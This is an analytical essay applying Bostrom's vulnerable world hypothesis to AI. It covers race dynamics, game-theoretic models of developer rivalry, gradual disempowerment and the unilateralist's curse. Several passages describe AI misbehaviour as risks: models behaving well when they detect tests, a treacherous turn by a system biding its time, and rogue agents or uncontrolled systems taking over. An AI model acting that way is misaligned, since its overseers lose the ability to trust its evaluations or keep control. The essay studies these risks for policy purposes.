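If AI improves faster than people notice what is going wrong, developers might cause a disaster they did not foresee. They might also foresee a disaster and carry on because their rivals would. Bostrom points out that extra caution by the leading developer could help if the risk is hidden (Type-0), at least until less cautious developers get the same technology. It may not help much if a few powerful rivals are driving each other on (Type-2a). It does almost nothing if the damage comes from many small decisions (Type-2b) or from a few people who want to cause it (Type-1).

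### What coordinated developers would do

A technology is a Type-0 vulnerability if its developers would still go ahead when fully coordinated, and would be wrong to. To apply this test to AI, we need some idea of how much risk coordinated developers would accept. Let B be the benefit if all goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe that the developers believe in. If the only alternative is never to build the technology, going ahead is worth it on average when

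(1 − p) × B > p × L, or equivalently p < B / (B + L).

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10 percent. The table applies this threshold to some invented cases. The "true risk" is the estimate that someone with all the relevant evidence would make.

| Risk developers believe in | True risk | What they would do if coordinated | Type if they go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Go ahead, rightly | None |
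| 1% | 60% | Go ahead, wrongly | Type-0 |
| 20% | 20% | Wait | Type-2a |
| 20% | 60% | Wait | Type-2a, and worse than they expect |

If developers correctly believe the risk is 20 percent and go ahead anyway, rivalry is the likely reason, since they would all prefer to wait. In the last case, developers go ahead because of rivalry and also underestimate the danger.

The threshold is too generous, because coordinated developers could also build the technology later. If waiting forfeits benefits worth D and lowers the risk from p to p′, it is better to wait when (p − p′) × (B + L) is greater than D. If the loss is still nine times the benefit, and the delay forfeits 2 percent of the benefit, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Coordinated developers might therefore wait even if they put the risk at only 1 percent, as Bostrom thinks the leaders of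 the Manhattan Project would have wanted to. A technology with a believed risk of 1 percent and a true risk of 60 percent is a clear Type-0 case only if the developers think that waiting would gain them almost nothing.

It also matters whose benefits and losses are counted. The founder of an AI company might gain a fortune and a place in history, and might accept a risk that most people would reject. If all the founders agreed to go ahead on that basis, they would be coordinated but still imposing a risk on everybody else. Their decision would be closer to Type-2a than to an honest mistake about what is good for humanity.

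Several heads of AI companies have said they favor slower development. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos that a slower pace would be better. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI all endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other.

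These statements are evidence for Type-2a, since they suggest the companies are going faster than their own leaders would choose together. But the leaders risk little by favoring a pause that nobody expects to happen. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were just after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Refusing wouldn't prove that, because a developer in a real Type-2a situation would also be reluctant to slow down alone.

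Slowing down is also different from stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped together, but the other two would. About a week after the essay, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try".

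So coordinated developers would probably still build very advanced AI, only more slowly, and the danger could belong partly to each type. Suppose the true risk is 40 percent at racing speed and 15 percent at the pace coordinated developers would choose, which they believe carries a risk of 3 percent. Rivalry is then responsible for 25 percentage points of the risk. The other 15 would remain without rivalry, because the developers would underestimate the risk of the slower pace.

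### How a publicly discussed danger can be hidden

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a completely hidden danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so nobody there has ever seen one. Its deserts are made of magnesium grains very thinly coated with magnesium oxide. A little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the magnesium, which would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would be safe mainly because they did not understand enough chemistry to start the fire. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

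The heads of AI companies write essays about the danger of AI, so it is not hidden in this way. But people can know that a danger exists and still be badly wrong about its size. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in 1945, knew about the atomic bomb project and had taught physics and chemistry. Yet he told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off. An AI developer could likewise read every argument for catastrophe, put the risk at 1 percent and be wrong. If MIRI is right that the risk is above 90 percent, the danger is hidden from that developer in the sense that matters for Type-0.

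Further testing won't necessarily correct the mistake. If models behave well when they detect signs of a test, developers could lower their estimate of the risk even though the models are no safer. A careful, well-coordinated project could make this error too, which is the best reason to think that part of the danger is Type-0.

Incentives could also produce the error. If developers underestimate the risk because their income and status depend on continuing their work, the disaster is partly a product of competition, although it looks like an innocent mistake. Nielsen argues in his 2025 essay that money tends to align people's beliefs with companies' short-term interests. But he thinks most disagreement about the risk is sincere, since skeptics want to stay alive even more than they want to get rich.

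### Small risks taken many times

The vulnerable world hypothesis requires a technology that makes devastation "extremely likely", and a 20 percent risk does not do that. There is some tension in Bostrom's paper here, because he classifies the 1 percent version of Castle Bravissimo as a Type-2a vulnerability and notes only that the harm is probabilistic. If the Manhattan Project had taken that risk once, life on Earth would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving. A single race to superintelligence with a 20 percent risk would similarly have the incentives of a Type-2a vulnerability without making devastation extremely likely.

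The tension is smaller if developers take the risk repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk each time | Total risk after 5 times | Total risk after 20 times | Times needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |

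AI companies release new models often, and the rivalry that makes them accept a risk once will probably still exist when the next model is ready. Repetition also lowers the risk that coordinated developers should accept each time. Suppose again that the loss is nine times the total benefit, but that the benefit comes in equal parts from 20 successive models. The highest risk worth accepting for each model then falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If developers weighed each model's risk against the whole benefit, each decision would look reasonable, but the series would very probably end in disaster.

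*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a lasting "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to take control. Misalignment or a malfunction would then be enough to trigger a loss of control. In the *Playbook*'s map of possible futures, most paths from this state eventually lead to that outcome. This only weakly supports the idea that a small continuing risk becomes a large one. The number of paths is weak evidence of how probable they are, just as the number of possible bad goals is weak evidence of which goal training will produce.

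Whether the risks add up depends on where they come from. After the Trinity test, a second bomb of the same kind carried almost no risk of igniting the atmosphere, because the first had not ignited it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a certain training method always produces a fatal system, and a 90 percent chance that it never does. The total risk from building 20 systems this way is still 10 percent, because if the first is safe, the other 19 are too.

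Many cases fall in between. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each new system carries a 19 percent risk if it is hard and a 1 percent risk if it is easy. The average risk for the first system is 10 percent, but the total over 20 systems is 58 percent, compared with 88 percent if each system carried an independent 10 percent risk. If developers instead start with a 10 percent risk and learn enough to halve it with each new system, the total never goes above about 19 percent, however many systems they build.

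Each more capable generation of AI is to some extent a new experiment, so the record of earlier models is less reassuring than the Trinity test was. The treacherous turn makes that record even weaker evidence, because a system waiting for an opportunity looks just like a safe one. The total risk is therefore most likely to approach certainty if capabilities keep growing while safety methods don't improve.

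### How the speed of change affects the type

If AI went from manageable to far beyond human ability in a few weeks, developers would have no smaller accidents to show them that they had underestimated the risk, and they might not get a second attempt. Even a coordinated project that took ordinary precautions could go ahead because its developers wrongly believed it was safe. A sudden jump would therefore be a reason to classify AI as Type-0.

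A jump would also defeat the usual way of making technology safe, which is to mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen calls this a just-in-time strategy. Asbestos and leaded gasoline did great harm before anyone dealt with them, but Nielsen thinks that for each such case there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. The strategy works only if the first problems are survivable and institutions have time to respond.

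However, a jump need not be hidden. If developers think one is fairly likely and carry on because a rival might reach it first, they are in a Type-2a situation, even if nobody knows when the jump will come.

Visible acceleration favors Type-2a more clearly. Each warning brings developers' estimate of the risk closer to the true risk, which makes it harder to explain their decision to continue as a mistake. Late 2026 looks much like this. METR has measured faster progress, models have broken into real companies' systems, and Amodei warned in a September essay, in Berkowitz's summary, that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. If that happened, the industry could hardly call it a complete surprise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. The obstacles it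 lists are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition, and better information about the risk would not by itself remove any of them.

If AI changes society slowly, people may never face a single decision dangerous enough to refuse. The harm could then come from a very large number of ordinary decisions, which favors classifying AI as Type-2b.

### Gradual disempowerment

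*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability and without any AI system trying to seize power. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

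Nobody has to intend this. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. A government that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. People have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI will soon have, and the resulting shortage of skilled people is one more reason to use AI. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it and does very little damage. The incentives are like those in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario.

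Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. They add that soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, which limits even dictators, and that an automated security force might remove this limit. Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government supports people who lose their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Aligning each AI system perfectly with its owner's wishes would not solve the problem.

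*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It also describes the process as non-linear, because small disruptions could weaken society for a long time before a critical event triggered a catastrophe.

However, gradual disempowerment doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of devastation very well. People might lose their share of economic and political influence while staying rich in absolute terms and while GDP rises quickly, without mass death or an economic collapse. This could count under the stricter version of the hypothesis, which covers extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's future potential. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.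 That could meet Bostrom's ordinary threshold.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods or political influence can organize against that loss. They act on their beliefs about AI as well as its actual effects, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the AI arrives.

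Events in 2026 give this objection some support. Berkowitz describes unpopular data centers, public panic about doom scenarios, and legislators who realized before the midterm elections that they could gain by cracking down on AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate in time, but answer that companies growing rich from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people and a strike or an election can change what they do. It weakens in the later stages, when people would have lost much of that bargaining power.

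### Recipes for ruin

AI could also lead to a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few ill-intentioned people are enough to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions that are simple and cheap to follow, could cause immense destruction, and would be very hard for governments to control. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would speed up science so much that people might quickly find recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never been found.

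In that case, AI would not itself be the black ball. Bostrom suggests adding strings between some of the balls in the urn metaphor, so that drawing one out pulls others out too. Superintelligence would have strings to a great many other inventions, and one of them could be black even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

Nuclear weapons show how much safety can depend on a single obstacle. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an easy way to produce either would remove most of the protection.

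Some people would use such an opportunity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who says the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked so far.

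Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them a future technology would require. Suppose the range of possible requirements spans three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely. Halving the number of willing people lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10 percent of the range.

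Nielsen thinks that training AI to refuse dangerous requests gives only unstable protection. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and everyone who pursues it is studying the same world. But people have to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies and open-source programmers may not accept the limits that a company sets for its customers. He also thinks that alignment research may have increased the overall danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start the present race.

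Amodei is more hopeful and argues that the same AI systems, if used well, will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. Nielsen had already warned in his 2025 essay that defense need not be as easy as attack. In a postscript, he considers the objection that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but people instead developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. This is a good reason not to treat disaster as inevitable, but those institutions took thousands of years to develop, and we may not have that long to adapt to AI.

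### Looking into the urn

All of these classifications rely on the metaphor of drawing balls from an urn, which some people reject. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that invention is not much like drawing balls at random, because technologies depend on earlier ones. Researchers could therefore map the possible paths, work out where the black balls are and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom's doubts about giving up technology in general to a car owner's despair at an engine with thousands of parts, when a mechanic can usually find the fault with only a rough understanding of how the parts work together.

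Bostrom partly anticipated this criticism. Besides the strings, he suggests that the urn is shaped like a tube, because people can't reach some inventions until they have made others. But he does not develop the idea of a map, which has some support from recent history. Nielsen describes how scientists working toward mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, came to fear that immune systems would not recognize the bacteria. They published a warning and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made such an organism.

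A map might be inaccurate, since even Castle Bravo's designers overlooked an important reaction in their own device. A good map would also help mainly with Type-0, where the risk is hidden. Developers who know a technology is dangerous may still have strong incentives to continue. Mirror bacteria were easier to give up than AI because no company was earning billions of dollars from them. A map could even attract people who want power. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several such people to start what became the leading AI companies.

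### Friendly worlds and fixed odds

Nielsen also states an opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis. The Friendly World Hypothesis is, roughly, that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization "near-inevitable", even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He thinks many people who work on advanced technology take this for granted, as he did for most of his life.

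The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and Nielsen says there is a continuum of positions between them. Both would be false if humanity had an even chance of acquiring such capabilities, and both could be true if some technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but very unlikely to end civilization. Someone can therefore reject the vulnerable world hypothesis without believing that AI is safe. For example, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is far too low to prove that the world is vulnerable, but it is still far too high for a friendly world.

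Nielsen at first thought that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He now thinks it also depends on contingent facts. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire department. Whether advanced AI is a black ball could similarly depend on how secure the world's computers are, and who can order synthetic DNA, when it arrives.

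In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risk very small with the right choices.

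This is a good objection to treating an estimate such as 10 percent as a fact of nature. But it doesn't show that AI is safe by default, because a default outcome already depends on what people do and on the institutions they have. An infection can be fatal by default even though a doctor could cure it. Amodei proposes measures that go well beyond current practice, including safety coordination with China and legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He does not say that catastrophe is extremely likely without them, but if the risk is small only when governments adopt measures like these, it is not small by default.

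Many people also make these choices. Suppose ten developers each build one system, and each system carries an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 65 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls only to 61 percent. If nine of them do so, it falls to 11 percent, nearly all of it from the tenth. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about safety. But the same competition can also lead a careful developer to accept more risk.

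## How rivalry leads developers to accept more risk

How much more risk a careful developer accepts under competition depends mainly on what it could gain by getting ahead and what it would lose in a disaster. A game with two developers and invented numbers shows how these two factors jointly affect the decision.

### A game with two developers

The two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both are careful, 12 percent if one rushes and 20 percent if both do. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses D, whoever caused it.

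Suppose D is 100. Two careful developers each have an expected payoff of 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. The table gives one developer's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 47 | −12 |
| Developer rushes | 76 | 20 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 20 each, although they would get 47 each if both were careful. The chance of disaster is also ten times what it would be then, even though neither developer has miscalculated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

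The outcome changes as D rises. Against a careful rival, rushing raises the expected prize from 49 to 88 and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing D, so it is worthwhile only if 0.1 × D is less than 39, or D is below 390. Against a rival who rushes, rushing adds 40 to the expected prize and 8 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile if D is below 500.

| Loss from a disaster (D) | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a rival who rushes | Result |
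|---|---|---|---|
| Below 390 | Rush | Rush | Both rush |
| 390 to 500 | Be careful | Rush | Trust decides |
| Above 500 | Be careful | Be careful | Both are careful |

In the middle range, each developer wants to do what the other does. If D is 450, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. If D is 400, it needs to be 89 percent sure that its rival will be careful.

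A developer's incentive to rush can change even if the technology doesn't. A developer that expects to lose 300 in a disaster will rush, while one that expects to lose 600 won't, even if the chances of disaster are the same. A company's leaders might at first think a disaster would mean a lawsuit and a bad year, and later come to think it would kill them and their families. That change of mind alone could make them careful, even without an agreement between rivals.

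But D includes only what the developer itself would lose. With D at 100, both developers rush even if the rest of the world would lose a billion in the disaster, because neither counts this risk externality.

The harm from losing the race also matters. If the loser suffers harm worth 100, instead of just missing the prize, the boundaries rise from 390 and 500 to 880 and 1,100. A government that fears conquest may therefore accept risks that a company facing only a drop in sales would not.

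### Numbers, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with more competitors and a sliding scale of precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

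Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, they don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The two effects balance when

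s × e / µ = 1/n, or s = µ / (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
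|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The effect of information on risk-taking surprised the model's creators. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all take the same precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win any other way. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader cuts its precautions to stay in front unless the second team is far behind.

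More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field is then more likely to include a very capable team that can win without taking big risks. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

The model assumes that teams choose once, that they cannot react to each other, and that the first AI decides the outcome, so these percentages are not forecasts. In most of these cases, it also treats a disaster as only somewhat worse than losing. In the two-developer game, an enmity of 1 corresponds to a D of zero, 0.5 to a D of 100, and 0.2 to a D of 400. Teams that expect to die in a disaster and could live with a rival's success belong in the bottom two rows or below them. Even there, teams take considerable risks once they know how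 capable they are.

### Races in which rivals can react

Real developers can wait, catch up and respond to what others do. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. A close race is the most dangerous kind if the states are only moderately hostile, or if the one behind is too weak to have much chance of winning, because that state then doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only slightly less capable than the leader will use the technology before it is safer for a chance to win, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

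Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because rivals respond by taking risks they had been avoiding. This risk compensation can occur in the two-developer game. If D is 600, both developers are careful and the risk is 2 percent. Suppose a safety breakthrough then halves every risk in the game, to 1, 6 and 10 percent. Rushing is now the better choice whenever D is below 890, so both developers rush and the risk rises to 10 percent. A breakthrough that cut every risk by a factor of more than ten would still help, because the risk would be below 2 percent even with both developers rushing.

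Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh cover firms that watch each other over time. In one, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. The solutions fall into much the same three ranges as in the simple game. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely.

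Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, since a firm that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model cannot respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. When firms can respond, they can reward a rival's restraint, but only if they can see it.

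In the other model, a firm that stops can never restart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped in time if they could observe each other perfectly. The result also depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. If firms think this is very unlikely, every solution of the model ends in disaster. If they think it is moderately likely, faster detection can at first make the outcome worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

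*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between AI companies. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that moves more slowly has more time for safety research at each stage. The table compares several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
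|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies follow a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |
| One of three adopts that limit alone | – | 57% |

The difference comes from how much safety a company wants in exchange for a month's delay. Under the common limit, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. In the three-company race, each company demands a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that. Another 0.5 points come from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

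The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the commercial contest would have to be to make companies race this fast, but it can't show that they will. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common limit lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest explains less of the difference. The companies choose the common limit to maximize their own joint payoff and ignore losses to outsiders, so it isn't ideal for everyone else.

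Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common pace on their own if each one immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the rest. The model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out what terrorists might do with published methods.

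Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same thing happens in the two-developer game when D is 300. If both developers rush, each can expect to lose 20, so they would be better off if neither had started. But a developer that is careful while its rival rushes can expect to lose 36, so rushing is still the better response to a rival that rushes.

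All these models assume that players calculate their best move. Experiments suggest that people also take risks for less calculated reasons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, a safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of losing everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

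The participants' unsafe choices reflected early habits, their opponents' behavior and the fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. Only the player who took a risk could lose by it, which shows that people were willing to endanger themselves to keep up. A game like this is weak evidence about executives who have billions of dollars and perhaps their lives at stake. But it suggests that making the danger to developers clearer may not be enough to deter them if they are also afraid of losing.

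### Whether anyone would want to win alone

A prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side would most like to win alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is false of states racing to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of an American race tend to believe, namely that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival.

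Katzke and Futerman point out that such a system would also endanger the state in the lead. Its rivals might attack its data centers before it finished, since a system that could defeat nuclear deterrence would threaten their survival. If the state lost control of a system that could overpower the world's armies, the system could overpower that state too. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, parliament and army. If these dangers are serious enough, both states would rather nobody built the system than win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and it corresponds to the middle range of the two-developer game.

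States that recognize the danger of superintelligence could still end up racing to build it. In one example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Since holding back looks riskier, the United States builds. The same reasoning leads to the test in the 1 percent version of Castle Bravissimo. If the United States could be sure that China was holding back, the 20 percent risk would fall to zero, and the 10 percent risk would be a good reason to stop.

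The conclusion follows only if national leaders believe in these dangers. A president who puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent and expects no attack may still prefer winning alone to any other outcome, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also reason that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in ability, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. If progress is more gradual, both the dangers they describe and the advantage from winning are smaller.

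Others have objected to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to agree on a moratorium. Such arguments could work partly by convincing leaders that racing endangers their own state, which would then need less persuasion to stop.

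### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers can take too much risk even if none of them wants to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them could take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

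Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would be a mistake, and that each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the system is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If release required a majority vote, the chance would be less than 0.02 percent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

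*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a sensible developer can partly correct for this. Suppose each of the ten developers is right 90 percent of the time, and one favors release but knows that the other nine have considered the same question and decided against it. If release was initially as likely to be good as bad, the odds are now about 43 million to one that it is bad, so the lone developer should conclude that its own judgment is mistaken.

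This correction tends to fail in a race, because a developer can't easily tell what its rivals think from what they do. If it sees nine others building advanced AI, it may conclude that all nine consider the risk acceptable. But some of them may privately think the risk is far too high and be building only because everyone else is.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people in this position from acting alone. But too much conformity can block good projects. If ten developers could each veto a good project, and each had a 10 percent chance of misjudging it, someone would block it 65 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent usually does more good than harm. This is a reasonable view of most inventions, because people can abandon the bad ones, but it is much less persuasive for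 a system that might be impossible to switch off.

The curse is stronger when more developers could take the step and when their errors are more independent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programs working on AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer developers can afford to train the most advanced models, and they read much the same evidence, so they may all make the same mistake. But rivalry can make the curse worse even among a few developers, because when the one with the lowest estimate of the risk moves first, the others feel they have to follow.

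### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Developers often defend their work by saying that if they don't build advanced AI, someone else will. Sometimes this is true only because so many people believe it. In the middle range of the two-developer game, each developer rushes if it expects the other to, so when both expect a rush, both expectations come true.

Bostrom replies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it still matters when each invention arrives and in what order. A vaccine is far more useful if scientists develop it before the pandemic than after. To justify building AI now, a developer would have to show that someone else would build it about as soon and no more safely.

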